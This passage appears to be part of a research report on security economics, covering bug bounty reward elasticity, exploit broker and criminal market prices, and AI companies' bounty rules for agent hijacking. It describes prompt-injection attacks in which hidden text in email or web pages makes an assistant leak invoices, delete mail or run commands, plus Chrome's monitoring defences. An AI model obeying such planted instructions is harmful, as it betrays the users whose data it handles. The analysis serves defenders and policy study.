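In October 2024, three months after the increase, Google launched a separate program for its Cloud products, with similar rewards. Wang and colleagues counted Cloud flaws with the main program's throughout, but the launch brought its own publicity. When they removed all Cloud flaws, which had made up about 40% of the main program's total before the split, the overall increase disappeared, but the increases in top-tier and high-merit flaws remained significant.

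This check has a weakness. In December, Google offered a large grant to a few top researchers in the main program but to none in Cloud, and the grant may have drawn them away from ordinary bounty work while the team was looking for an effect. Still, the evidence that higher pay increased the total is weak, and the evidence on the most valuable flaws is stronger.

A version of the paper with later data adds a placebo test that treats each comparison program as if it had received the increase instead. The gap between the main program and the others widened after the real increase, but no similar gap followed the pretended ones. With only three programs, this is a visual check rather than a formal test.

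The same version covers the programs up to September 2025. The total number of flaws found in the main program kept growing, but finds of top-tier and high-merit flaws tapered off later in the year. Wang and colleagues suggest that these flaws may have become harder to find after researchers found so many in late 2024. If so, part of the high elasticity came from researchers finding existing flaws sooner, which is still worth paying for when attackers are looking for the same flaws. But the effect would fade unless new code kept introducing more.

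The number of newcomers also grew in 2025, as did the number who found at least one flaw. The flat figure therefore covers only the first six months. The later growth may be a delayed response to the rewards, or AI tools may have made it easier to start hunting for bugs.

By then one of the comparison programs had also changed, because Google added AI products to its abuse program in 2025. Reports of flaws there increased, and most of the additional high-merit flaws in the comparison programs were in those AI products. This agrees with Akgul and colleagues' survey, in which researchers ranked scope above reward. Newly added products probably also contain more flaws that nobody has looked for yet.

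Two other influences are hard to rule out. Wang and colleagues could not measure how many flaws Google's software contained at any given time, and a major new feature could add flaws, so researchers might find more without extra effort. Rival buyers could also have changed what they paid. The team knew of no major change at the main competing bounty programs but could not check every program or exploit broker.

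### More researchers without more discoveries

More searching does not always uncover more flaws. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) studied the platform Bugcrowd during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many people lost their jobs or went on leave. They had more time and fewer other ways to earn money, so they started hunting for bugs even though the rewards had not gone up. The study compares March to May of each year from 2017 to 2021 to avoid seasonal effects.

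| Bugcrowd, March to May | 2019 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Valid reports | 9,525 | 25,864 |
| Paid reports | 3,444 | 4,232 |
| Chance that a valid report earned money | 36% | 16% |
| Valid reports to public programs | 5,417 | 17,429 |
| Distinct flaws in public programs | 1,109 | 1,145 |

The number of active researchers rose by 72% in a year and the number of valid reports by 172%, but the number of paid reports rose by just 23%. Paid reports are a good measure of distinct flaws because duplicates normally earn no money on Bugcrowd. The number of paid reports had risen by 21% the year before, when there was no pandemic. Average earnings per valid report fell by 66%, to $122.

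The contrast was greatest in public programs, which anyone can join. Researchers sent them about 12,000 more valid reports than in the previous spring, but those reports revealed only 36 more distinct flaws. Most newcomers had no invitations to private programs yet, so they were mostly searching the same software. Few stayed, and the group that joined in the spring of 2020 submitted 89% fewer reports a year later, compared with declines of 43% to 62% for earlier groups.

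Zrahia and colleagues argue that there were too few programs. They estimate that researchers could have found more than twice as many distinct flaws if the number of programs had grown as fast as the number of reports. This assumes the newcomers would have done as well on new software as on old. That is plausible for easy flaws, since a new program usually has many of them, but less plausible for difficult ones, which the newcomers had shown little sign of finding.

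The pandemic figures also show how misleading a count of valid reports can be. If a higher reward attracted a similar crowd, elasticity would appear high to a company that counted reports but near zero to one that counted distinct flaws. Google's figures avoid this problem because Wang and colleagues removed the duplicates.

### Why the estimates differ

The HackerOne, Google and Bugcrowd results are compatible if people who respond little to pay find most of the flaws, while a few skilled researchers find most of the difficult ones and choose their targets partly by pay. Sridhar and Ng mention that the top 7% of researchers on HackerOne submitted nearly 40% of the valid reports. Even a large response from such a group would raise the total number of valid reports only modestly.

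This does not explain why severe flaws at Google had an elasticity of only 0.24 when top-tier flaws had one of 7.24. The likely reason is that researchers can choose a product, and therefore its tier, before they start, but learn how severe a flaw is only after finding it. A higher reward for one group of products can therefore redirect a lot of effort to them without making severe flaws much easier to find. If so, the top-tier figure mostly measures how easily researchers change targets rather than how much total effort grows.

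Oyama and colleagues cite the low HackerOne elasticity to argue that companies cannot easily use higher rewards to win back researchers put off by burdensome rules. Their model is about experts looking for severe flaws, and the Google estimate for severe flaws gives them some support, although its confidence interval reaches 0.58. They also report one sign that professionals do care about pay. In 2025, the maintainer of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, acknowledged that even reducing the reward makes a program less attractive to some highly skilled researchers.

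### Applying the estimates to AI agents

Elasticity greatly affects how often a fix comes before an attack. In the earlier example, the fix came first 39% of the time when researchers searched as fast as attackers. If the company doubles its reward and researchers' finds increase in line with the Google estimates, the fix comes first 43% of the time with an elasticity of 0.24 and 55% of the time with an elasticity of 1.34.

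Product and framework flaws in agents are the closest match to the flaws in these studies, and many of the same professionals can look for them. The Google results suggest that a company can attract these professionals to a particular agent by paying well for flaws in it. Report counts will be even smaller than Google's, though, because few agent products are as large as Google's whole range of services. If a company received two serious reports in the six months before it raised its rewards and four in the six months after, it would have learned almost nothing about elasticity.

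Higher rewards for model flaws could bring in many more reports without many more useful discoveries. Contestants in Gray Swan's competition kept finding successful attacks at a steady rate until it closed, so a larger prize would probably have produced more. Many of these might have exploited the same weakness with different wording. This would repeat Bugcrowd's experience, except that duplicates are harder to identify among model flaws.

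Many makers of AI products and free frameworks pay no bounties, and none of the estimates covers a move from zero to a first reward. The elasticity is undefined in that case because an increase from zero can't be expressed as a percentage. The behaviour of incidental researchers suggests that the first few hundred dollars could matter more than a later increase of the same size.

An elasticity measured at one company also overstates the overall gain if the company drew its new researchers away from other companies. Suppose higher rewards bring a company ten more serious flaws, but the researchers who found them would otherwise have found six equally serious ones elsewhere, so the net gain is four. If rivals then match the increase, researchers have less reason to move, and each company pays more for a smaller gain.

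The evidence is mixed on whether new bounty programs poach researchers from existing ones. Maillart and colleagues found that new programs on HackerOne reduced the number of reports existing ones received. Sridhar and Ng object that the cause could run the other way, because companies may join when existing programs are already receiving many reports. Their own estimate, which allows for this, was imprecise and not statistically significant, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 fewer monthly reports per new program to about 0.2 more. Poaching could be especially harmful to agent security if well-funded companies draw away researchers who would otherwise have examined the free frameworks that many agents share.

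All the elasticities also come from before AI tools became common in bug hunting. The HackerOne data end in January 2020, and Google's main estimates end in December 2024. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026) covers the transition, using 120,918 bug reports from 101 open-source projects between January 2024 and September 2026. It finds that reports involving AI tend to be more complete but are not necessarily more valid.

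AI could make supply more elastic, because a researcher who sees a higher reward can buy more computing time right away instead of waiting until they have free time. But if everyone's tools find the same flaws, a higher reward could mostly bring in more duplicates, as in the spring of 2020 on Bugcrowd, when valid reports to public programs more than tripled but the number of distinct flaws hardly changed.

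## What exploit brokers and criminals pay

A researcher can sometimes earn far more by selling a flaw than by reporting it. According to ForkLog's *The zero-day market*, the exploit broker Crowdfense offers up to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $5 million for Android. Google set its record for a single bounty in 2022, when it paid $605,000 for a chain of five Android flaws.

Few bounty programs could match brokers' advertised prices, but they may not have to. Sellers often receive much less than the maximum, and brokers may have little use for most agent hijacks.

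### What a broker buys

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a flaw is worth only what a buyer expects to gain from it. A government agency usually wants a period of secret access to someone's phone or network, so a broker selling to it needs an exploit that works almost every time and doesn't alert the victim. On a modern phone, this usually takes a chain of several flaws. The first might run the attacker's code inside the browser, the second break out of the browser's sandbox, and the third take control of the whole device. Zero-click chains, which work without any action by the victim, cost the most.

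Reliability affects the price even for a single flaw. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), which AI agents compiled from court records, leaks and press reports, includes a Linux exploit that the researcher Charlie Miller described in a 2007 paper. One US agency offered Miller $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition. Another agency had offered $10,000.

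Buyers also pay for exclusivity, since each additional user makes the attack more likely to be noticed. *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* lists a 2024 forum advertisement for an exploit of Fortinet's remote-access software at about $30,000, or $60,000 for an exclusive sale. At those prices, the seller would need at least three ordinary buyers to earn more than from one exclusive buyer.

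Government buyers expect the seller to keep an exploit working after the sale, because a routine software update can break it without fixing the flaw behind it. *What Is a Bug Worth?* lists this obligation alongside exclusivity, and adds that government sales take longer than any other kind.

Buyers and sellers have trouble trusting each other because a seller who explains a flaw before being paid has given it away. In *Introducing the Half-Day*, d'Antoine (2026) writes that customers generally can't inspect an exploit before they buy it. Loeb (2016) writes that emails leaked from Hacking Team, an Italian spyware company, showed a high level of distrust between buyers and sellers.

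Paying in instalments shifts part of the risk to the seller, because the buyer can stop paying if the software's maker fixes the flaw before the last instalment. Hacking Team bought one exploit for Adobe's Flash software for $45,000, paying half first and a quarter in each of two later months. For another, it split the payments 60%, 20% and 20%.

### Published offers

TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* reproduces the prices that Crowdfense, based in the United Arab Emirates, was advertising in early 2026. The prices are part of a $30 million buying program that Crowdfense announced in 2024.

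| Target | Crowdfense's offer |
|---|---|
| iPhone, zero-click chain | $5–7 million |
| Android, zero-click chain | $5 million |
| Chrome on a phone, one click | $2–3 million |
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $1.5 million |
| Windows, zero-click chain | $1 million |
| WordPress, Apache or Microsoft's web server | $500,000 |
| Outlook | $300,000 |
| Microsoft Exchange or SharePoint | $250,000 |
| Cisco or Fortinet firewall | $100,000 |
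| D-Link or Netgear home router | $50,000 |

Prices depend on both how hard the target is to break and what the buyer gains. Spies have used a single firewall exploit against hundreds of victims, yet Crowdfense offers no more than $100,000 for this type of exploit. TrendAI considers such exploits underpriced for the access they provide. An exploit for an agent that can read a whole company's mail might not sell for a high price either, if the agent were easy to hijack.

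Zerodium, the first broker to publish a full price list, offered up to $2.5 million for an Android exploit in 2019. It appears to have closed in early 2025, according to SecurityWeek. Chinese brokers once published prices too, but TrendAI reports that new regulations have pushed most of them out of public view.

In September 2023, the Russian broker Operation Zero raised its maximum price for complete iPhone and Android exploit chains from $200,000 to $20 million, according to SecurityWeek's *Russian Zero-Day Acquisition Firm Offers $20 Million for Android, iOS Exploits*. Operation Zero said the end user was a country outside NATO. In March 2025 it offered up to $4 million for Telegram exploits, and by August its founder, Sergey Zelenyuk, had reportedly cut the price for phone exploits to $2.5 million.

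The US Treasury and State Department sanctioned Operation Zero and Zelenyuk on February 24, 2026. This was the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act against a foreign exploit broker, according to Rescana's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero for Theft and Sale* (2026). An American researcher who sells to Operation Zero now risks prosecution, whatever price the broker advertises. Crowdfense is not under US sanctions, and ForkLog reports that its clients include allied governments.

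### Confirmed sales

The case behind the sanctions gives one of the few recent prices that a buyer actually paid. Peter Williams, a general manager at the US defence contractor L3Harris, stole eight zero-day exploits from the company and sold them to Operation Zero between 2022 and 2025. He received $1.3 million in cryptocurrency, about $162,500 per exploit, and a US court sentenced him to 87 months in prison. One contract, from December 2023, was for $2 million, more than he received in total.

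*Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* finds that the $20 million offer was more than 120 times this average. The comparison is misleading because the offer was for a complete chain of phone exploits, while the stolen exploits may have been single parts of a chain or aimed at other products. Williams was also in a poor position to bargain because he was selling stolen goods.

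Older sales show how far a price can fall in negotiation. Hacking Team paid $80,500 for an Adobe Reader exploit listed at $100,000 (81% of the asking price) and $95,000 for a Windows exploit listed at $150,000 (63%). Sellers may also have to pay an intermediary, and several brokers have described commissions of about 15%.

Most of the confirmed sales took place before 2017, and advertised prices have risen a lot since then. In 2012 the going rate for an iPhone exploit was $100,000 to $250,000. Confirmed sales are also an unusual sample, because they became public only through a leak, a prosecution or a seller who chose to talk. Zelenyuk suggested in 2023 that Crowdfense and Zerodium were probably paying more than they advertised.

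### What a $1 million offer is worth to the seller

Suppose a broker advertises $1 million and pays half on delivery, a quarter a month later and the last quarter a month after that. Let $m$ be the chance that the flaw survives any given month without a fix, $k$ the number of months it takes to complete a sale, and $g$ the chance that the buyer accepts the exploit after testing it. If the price is $H$, the seller can expect

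$$V = H\,g\,m^k\,(0.5 + 0.25m + 0.25m^2)$$

If the flaw has a 10% risk of being fixed each month and the sale takes three months, there is a 73% chance that the flaw will still be open at the end. If the buyer then has a 70% chance of accepting it, the chance of a sale is 51%. A seller who completes the sale can expect 93% of the price, because a fix may cancel one or both of the later instalments. The $1 million offer is therefore worth about $473,000. If the buyer also bargains the price down by 20% and an intermediary takes 15% of the rest, the value falls to about $322,000.

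These probabilities are guesses, but the calculation shows why a bounty doesn't have to equal the headline price. To be as attractive as trying the broker first, the bounty would have to be about $412,000 rather than $322,000, because in this example there is a 22% chance that the broker turns the seller down and the flaw is still open to report.

The true figure may be lower, because turning a flaw into a reliable exploit can take weeks of work that a bounty program doesn't require, and the calculation leaves out conscience, legal risk and public credit. But someone with several interested buyers would need more.

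### Whether an agent hijack fits this trade

TrendAI's list of Crowdfense prices has none for an AI assistant, agent or agent framework, and neither does *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which has roughly 150 prices. This is weak evidence that brokers don't buy agent hijacks, since they can negotiate privately and Crowdfense lists some products without a price. At least one defensive buyer does name AI targets. TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative (ZDI) buys flaws and reports them to the makers, and its 2026 Pwn2Own contest in Ireland paid $1.2 million for exploits of phones, printers and other products, including AI infrastructure and coding tools, according to SecurityWeek.

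Brokers have good reason to be uninterested in planted text. A phone exploit fails once the flaw is fixed, but planted text can also fail when the agent's maker changes the model, its instructions or the filter in front of it. If the text in the example above had an even chance of failing each month, the $1 million offer would be worth only about $60,000 to the seller, and a broker who knew this would not offer $1 million.

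Results also vary from one attempt to the next. If a text works one time in five, an attacker who sends five emails has a 67% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. That may suit a criminal with thousands of targets, but a spy who wants one diplomat's mail would leave several suspicious messages in that inbox, any of which could reveal the method.

Planted text is also cheap to produce. The prize pool in Gray Swan's competition came to less than $5 per successful attack. Some participants surely competed for fun or recognition, and the attacks worked in staged scenarios. Still, a buyer has little reason to pay a broker's price for something a few hundred people can produce in such numbers.

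A product flaw should hold its value better because the buyer can write new text whenever the old text stops working. An undiscovered route for sending data out of Copilot, for example, could stay useful through several changes of model. But once Microsoft learns of the flaw, it can fix it on its own servers for every customer at once. By contrast, many customers run Exchange on their own machines, so an exploit remains useful against those that are slow to update. The same is true of framework flaws, which makes them the best fit for a broker's catalogue.

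A hijack could still be valuable mainly because of what the agent can access. If an assistant has permission to read an employee's mail, files and code, an attacker who hijacks it can collect all three without breaking into the employee's computer. A coding agent may also hold passwords or keys to other systems, and some agents can spend money. The Hacker News' *Critical x402 SDK Flaw Could Let Malicious APIs Drain AI Agents' Token* (2026) describes three flaws, since patched, in software that lets agents make payments. One could have caused an agent that approves payments automatically to lose its whole balance. A thief could profit from such a flaw without a broker.

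A hijack may be easier to sell as a service than as an exploit. i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacks for government clients, priced breaking into an email inbox at $10,000 to $75,000, according to company documents leaked in 2024. The client pays for the mail and doesn't need to know how i-Soon obtained it. At those rates, an attack that opened a dozen inboxes that clients wanted would be worth $120,000 to $900,000, even if it stopped working a week later. But the attacker would have to reach people whom a client wanted to spy on, which is much harder than reaching a dozen people at random.

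### Criminal markets

Criminals use far fewer zero-days than governments and their suppliers do. Google tracked 90 zero-days that attackers used in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) attributes nine of them to groups that were probably or certainly after money, up from five in 2024. For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to commercial spyware companies and their customers than to traditional state espionage groups.

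In one criminal campaign, attackers stole data through flaws in Oracle's business software as early as August 2025, weeks before a patch was available, then emailed executives to demand money. Attackers who hijack a business agent with access to a company's files could get the same kind of material for extortion.

Criminals also advertise zero-days to each other. Antipov (2026), in *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, reports on a study by the Russian security company BI.ZONE of advertisements posted on criminal sites between January and October 2026. Microsoft products accounted for 32% of the offers, WordPress for 15% (mostly through its third-party plugins), and Fortinet and Linux for 7% each. About a third of the exploits let an attacker run code on someone else's machine, and 27% give an attacker more control over a machine they have already entered.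 Antipov also names other products, ranging from WinRAR to payment terminals, but no AI agents or frameworks.

Some of these deals closed in less than six hours, much faster than a company can triage a bounty report. According to CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026), 77% of the advertised flaws never received a public description. Those flaws may have stayed secret and useful, or some may never have existed. BI.ZONE did not confirm that the exploits worked, and only a quarter of the sellers claimed that theirs worked on current versions of the software.

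Asking prices on these sites are mostly lower than the brokers' offers. Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026) includes an $80,000 exploit for Joomla, a system for building websites. *Sale of a 1-day with mass shell access* (2026), also from Positive Technologies, describes a flaw priced at $11,000 that the seller says affects about 1,000 systems, or about $11 per system. A bounty program could afford to compete with the $11,000 price. But these are asking prices from anonymous sellers, so they are weak evidence of what buyers pay.

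Exploits sold to governments can end up with criminals. ForkLog describes Coruna, a kit of 23 iPhone exploits probably written by a US defence contractor. An espionage group used it against Ukrainians, and later another group put it on fake cryptocurrency sites to steal from visitors' wallets. An exploit that a researcher sells to a broker with respectable clients may therefore reach thieves a few years later.

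### Attacks on real AI systems

Criminals are interested in AI systems, but many of the recorded attacks do not involve planted text. Hackers took over AI model servers exposed to the internet in an operation known as Bizarre Bazaar, according to Aviatrix. In October 2026, someone published a version of LiteLLM, software that connects applications to AI models, with a hidden program for stealing passwords and keys. AISLE, a security company whose work Vlcek describes in *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, says it detected the program three minutes after release. Attackers have also exploited conventional coding errors in Langflow.

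These attacks gave attackers access to computing power or credentials without manipulating a model. While such routes remain open, criminals have less reason to pay for a hijack that works only some of the time. That could change as companies close the easier routes. Criminals were already building tools for indirect prompt injection by August 2026.

Criminals also use forums to discuss how to use AI in attacks. BI.ZONE found threads on the subject on at least seven forums, compared with isolated posts before 2025, according to CNews' *Теневой ИИ* (2026). An attacker who can use AI to find flaws has less need to buy them. Constantin reported in *Hackers' AI agents found a zero-day in 11 minutes, Amazon says* (November 2026) that a group's agents had found an unknown flaw in MONAI Label, a tool for labelling medical images. Nobody had to buy this flaw, so a price list would not have recorded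 it. The US government then told its agencies to patch it.

### Whether bounties must match the brokers

Brokers offer far more for phone exploits than bounties and prizes do. Crowdfense's lowest offer for a zero-click phone chain is $5 million, 20 times the largest Pwn2Own phone prize that TrendAI lists. For a home router exploit, Crowdfense offers $50,000, only twice the top prize. Even so, ZDI has bought thousands of flaws since 2005, and Google paid $17 million to more than 700 people in 2025. Many researchers evidently report flaws without being offered a broker's price.

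This is only indirect evidence of how many researchers would refuse to sell, since most of the flaws Google paid for would not have interested a broker. Researchers who do sell are also unlikely to say so, and those who had left to work for brokers were probably not in Akgul and colleagues' sample.

*Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, published in the journal *Management Science*, models a company that faces people with different opportunities to profit from a flaw. The company searches for the flaw itself and offers one reward $r$ to any outsider who reports it first. If searcher $i$ puts in effort $e_i$, the chance of being first is

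$$p_i = \frac{e_i}{D + \sum_j e_j}$$

Here $D$ measures how hard the flaw is to find, and the sum covers everyone searching, including the company. A finder who could make $v$ by misusing or selling the flaw reports it if $r$ is at least $v$.

The reward affects people differently depending on $v$. Those with little to gain from misuse would not have searched without a bounty, and now they do. Others would have searched in order to attack, but they report the flaw instead because the bounty is worth at least as much to them. The paper calls this attack diversion. People who could make more than $r$ still attack. The company can benefit from the bounty without winning over everyone in this last group, because diverting an attacker is worthwhile only if the reward needed is small enough relative to the harm the attacker would do.

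An invented example shows when matching a broker's price would make sense. Suppose one of ten people is certain to find a flaw in Copilot, and each is equally likely to find it first. Seven would report it for $10,000, two would require $100,000, and the tenth, who could sell it to the broker in the earlier example, would require $412,000. As before, a leak would cost Microsoft $1 million and its customers $10 million.

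| Reward | People who would report | Expected cost to Microsoft | Expected cost including customers' losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 7 of 10 | $307,000 | $3.3 million |
| $100,000 | 9 of 10 | $190,000 | $1.2 million |
| $412,000 | 10 of 10 | $412,000 | $412,000 |

Considering only its own costs, Microsoft would choose the $100,000 reward and accept a one-in-ten chance of an attack. Matching the broker's price is much cheaper once customers' losses are included. So a company that considers only its own costs doesn't need to match brokers' prices, but bounties may have to match them for the most damaging flaws when outsiders bear most of the loss.

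In the paper's model, the company also sets rewards lower than would be best for society, even though it is assumed to bear the full loss from an attack. One reason is that everyone gets the same reward. Raising it to attract the few people with lucrative alternatives also means paying more to the many who would have accepted less, and it encourages more of them to search. The company therefore sets the reward too low to attract some people whom it could have diverted cheaply. Apple limits this problem by paying at most half of the maximum for a report without a working exploit, so the largest payments go to people who could have sold one.

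In the model, a bounty always makes the system safer overall, but it can lead the remaining attackers to search harder. This happens because the company searches less once outsiders are helping, which gives attackers a better chance of finding a flaw first. An AI company that opened a bounty program and then shrank its internal security team would lose some of the benefit.

The economic model is based on a single flaw that the company fixes immediately, which fits a missing permission check much better than a flaw in an AI model. If thousands of texts can fool an AI model, buying one from a would-be attacker does not prevent the attack, because the attacker can look for another. Bounties could still help if they kept skilled people occupied, but the company would have to keep paying them.

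### The half-day argument

AI may be reducing what brokers can afford to pay. d'Antoine, who writes for the security firm Margin Research, calls an exploit a "half-day" if the software's maker doesn't know about the flaw but someone will probably find it soon because AI models are searching the software so heavily. The term places it between a zero-day, which uses a flaw unknown to the maker, and an n-day, which uses a flaw that is already public.

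d'Antoine's argument starts with exclusivity. A buyer pays for the belief that nobody else knows about the flaw. Many of the best offensive researchers now work for AI companies and are teaching models what only a few specialists used to know. Popular software is the obvious material for training and testing these models, and it is also what brokers most want to attack. A customer may therefore pay for an exploit that a rival already has, or that the maker fixes the following week. Researchers who used someone else's AI model to find the flaw also can't be sure that the finding stayed private.

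Recent results suggest that some flaws are becoming much cheaper to find. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* tested publicly available models on a critical flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine that was not in their training data. The best model at the start of the period failed after 25 hours and $350. In July 2026 a model found the flaw for $43, and in September one did so in 13 minutes for about $4. Pixee (2026) reports that an AI model found a serious WordPress flaw for about $25, while brokers were offering up to $500,000 for an exploit of that kind.

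Someone still has to turn a finding into a reliable exploit, but AI is helping with that too. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) describes how the company XBOW combined three flaws into a working attack on Chrome in six days. Google has since fixed all three.

Vlcek draws the opposite conclusion from brokers' prices. The top offer rose from $1.5 million in 2016 to $2.5 million in 2019 and is now $7 million to $9 million, which is hard to explain if good exploits are becoming common. Vlcek thinks flaws that only one party can find are worth more than ever, even though those that everyone's model can find have lost nearly all their value. AISLE sells AI tools for finding flaws, so it benefits if people believe some tools find what others miss.

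Rising prices can't settle the question, because Crowdfense's offers date from 2024, before the 2026 cost reductions that Xint measured. A broker can also leave an old offer on its website at no cost. The two arguments are compatible, since d'Antoine's applies to heavily searched software and Vlcek's to flaws that are still hard to find. Researchers are already searching agent products heavily. In July 2026, AISLE announced that its AI had found a flaw in the code editors Cursor, VS Code and Google Antigravity that let an attacker run code after one click.

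If d'Antoine is right, bounties become more competitive even if their amounts stay the same. In the earlier example, raising the monthly risk of a fix from 10% to 30% cuts the value of the $1 million offer from $473,000 to about $191,000, before bargaining and commission. The drop comes mainly from the three months a sale takes, so a bounty program that pays within a few weeks gains an advantage over a slow government buyer. It gains much less over a criminal who can close a deal in six hours or use the flaw the same day. If flaws are fixed sooner, that criminal also has a reason to attack sooner and hit more victims at once, before someone else's model finds the same flaw.

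## What AI companies pay for hijacking flaws in their products

AI companies offer far less for a hijacking flaw than brokers offer for a phone exploit. Most of the top rewards that could apply to a hijacking flaw are between $7,500 and $30,000. A researcher's reward can depend more on how the company classifies the attack than on how much harm it could do.

### The programs compared

The table covers six programs that pay for at least some hijacks.

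| Program | What counts | What is excluded | Proof required | Rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Security flaws in OpenAI's products | Safety problems that involve no security flaw | Enough to confirm the flaw; a reliable demonstration can earn more | Up to $30,000 for critical flaws in core products, $100,000 for exceptional ones, $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Planted text that makes an agent leak data or do harm | Jailbreaks | The attack works at least half the time | Up to $7,500 |
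| Google AI program | Changes to a victim's account or data; theft of data | Jailbreaks; planted text that only affects what the model writes | A verifiable attack | Up to $20,000, or $30,000 with bonuses |
| Chrome's agent features | Breaches of the agent's security boundaries | Attacks that the boundaries stop | A demonstrated breach | Up to $20,000 |
| Anthropic | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Jailbreaks, harmful answers, invented facts | A working demonstration | Vary; $100 if the report only leads to a change in the documentation |
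| 0DIN | Making an agent read, change or execute something it should not | For agents, attacks that only affect the model's output | The forbidden action itself | $1,000–5,000 to read, $2,500–7,500 to change, $5,000–15,000 to execute |

OpenAI pays much less for flaws reported through its safety program than through its security program. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that OpenAI increased its security rewards in November. The midpoints of the ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. The safety program's top reward was $7,500 when it opened in March, according to Quinn's coverage of the launch for the news site DIGIT. A hijack that OpenAI treats purely as a safety issue therefore earns at most a quarter of the maximum reward for a non-exceptional critical security flaw in ChatGPT.

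OpenAI's November increase included larger bonuses for researchers in the higher tiers of a loyalty scheme. Researchers usually do better by moving between programs, but the bonuses may keep some of them searching long enough to learn the product well. OpenAI also applied the new ranges to reports still awaiting a reward, and topped up rewards it had paid in the previous 30 days. Without back pay, a researcher who expects an increase has a reason to delay reporting a flaw until it comes. Google made a similar promise when it revised its Chrome rewards in October, according to *Google will pay you up to $20,000 for Chrome security bugs* (Gangwar, 2026).

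Google opened its AI bug bounty program in October 2025. It sorts products into three tiers, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. For flagship products, such as Gemini and the main Workspace apps, Google pays up to $20,000 for reports of "rogue actions", which are attacks that change a victim's account or data. It pays up to $15,000 for reports of sensitive data theft, and up to $10,000 in the lowest tier. Bonuses for quality and novelty can raise the top reward to $30,000, according to Particle.news' *Google Launches Dedicated AI Bug Bounty With Rewards Up to $30,000*. Google previously handled AI flaws under its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which set a maximum reward of $13,337.

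Google's program covers some prompt injection, although SecurityWeek reported that it was out of scope. Briefly's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives examples of qualifying attacks, including planted text that makes Google Home unlock a door or causes someone's email to be summarised and the summary sent to the attacker. Google excludes planted text that only changes what the model writes.

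Chrome's bug bounty has a separate category for the browser's AI agent. In the post announcing the agent's defences, Google calls the model that plans the agent's actions "inherently vulnerable" to planted text, so it surrounds that model with checks. A second model, which has no access to the web page, can block any action that doesn't serve the user's request. Another check limits which sites the agent can read from and send data to. Google pays for breaches of these boundaries. A researcher whose text manipulates the planning model but breaches no boundary would presumably earn nothing.

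Anthropic's public program covers infrastructure and code, and the company asks researchers to send jailbreaks and similar problems to a separate email address. It pays one bounty when several flaws have the same underlying cause. For the first month after release, it treats any beta product as non-core, which presumably means a lower bounty. OpenAI, by contrast, sets aside bonus money for researchers who test newly launched features. OpenAI's approach seems better suited to agents, since researchers are most likely to find flaws in new features and attackers have had no head start on them.

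Mozilla's 0DIN buys reports of hijacking flaws in other companies' products. In April 2026, its *Program Scope* listed OpenAI's Atlas browser, Microsoft's Copilot and the code editor Cursor. Researchers therefore have a second buyer, whose rules may suit their finding better. For planted text that makes Atlas run commands, 0DIN offers up to $15,000, twice the top reward in OpenAI's safety program. For planted text that only makes Atlas leak data, it offers up to $5,000, so OpenAI is the better buyer if the attack works often enough to qualify.

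Microsoft runs a bounty program for Copilot. In 2025 it raised the rewards for flaws of moderate severity and extended the program to more consumer versions of Copilot, including those for WhatsApp and Telegram, according to MediaPost. Raising the lower rewards may matter more than it seems, because several of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed focused most on the lower rewards.

Other companies offered less. The Future of Life Institute's *Bug Bounties for Model Vulnerabilities* (2025) compared seven developers in July 2025. It listed no program for the Chinese company DeepSeek and described Meta's as restricted to privacy and security issues, such as extracting a model's training data.

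Companies pay much more for the worst conventional flaws than for hijacking flaws. Arghire (2026), in *Google Introduces $250,000 Root-in-Cloud Bug Bounty Reward*, reports that Google offers $250,000 for a flaw that gives an attacker full administrative control in its cloud, 12.5 times the base reward for the worst hijack of Gemini. Control of a cloud system could expose many customers at once, while planted text usually has to reach each victim separately. This justifies only part of the difference, because an attacker can email the text to a thousand people for almost nothing.

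### One hijack under two sets of rules

Suppose a researcher finds that an email with hidden instructions can hijack an AI assistant. When an employee asks the assistant to go through the week's mail, it sends all the invoices to the attacker. The attack works in four attempts out of ten.

The next table shows the maximum bounties, before bonuses, for this hijack and some variations. The amounts apply if Google counts the assistant as a flagship product and OpenAI counts it as a core one.

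| What the researcher shows | Google | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant sends out invoices in 4 attempts out of 10 | $15,000 | $0 |
| It sends them out in 6 attempts out of 10 | $15,000 | $7,500 |
| It deletes the mail in 6 attempts out of 10 | $20,000 | $7,500 |
| It sends out invoices through a critical security flaw in the product | $15,000 or more | $30,000 |
| It writes a false summary and does nothing else | Probably $0 | Probably $0 |

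The original attack earns nothing from OpenAI because it falls short of the 50% threshold. Google's reviewers might also pay less for an unreliable attack. Google's older abuse rules graded reports by how likely a real attack was and how much harm it would do. For high-impact attacks, the reward fell from as much as $13,337 at high likelihood to $1,337 at low likelihood. Grading seems fairer than a threshold because a researcher whose attack works 40% of the time still has a reason to report it.

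The two companies differ in how they handle a report that fits two categories (fourth row). SecurityWeek reports that a single Google panel reviews each report and pays the highest reward available under its abuse or security rules. OpenAI moves a report between its programs according to "scope and ownership", so a researcher who thinks a hijack is a security flaw may still receive the safety reward.

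A researcher could earn a bounty for reporting a false summary if they showed that it would lead to real harm, such as persuading an employee to pay a fake invoice. OpenAI considers reports of harmful agent actions that are not on its list if the harm is plausible and material. Under its older rules, Google accepted reports of planted text that affected decisions about a victim.

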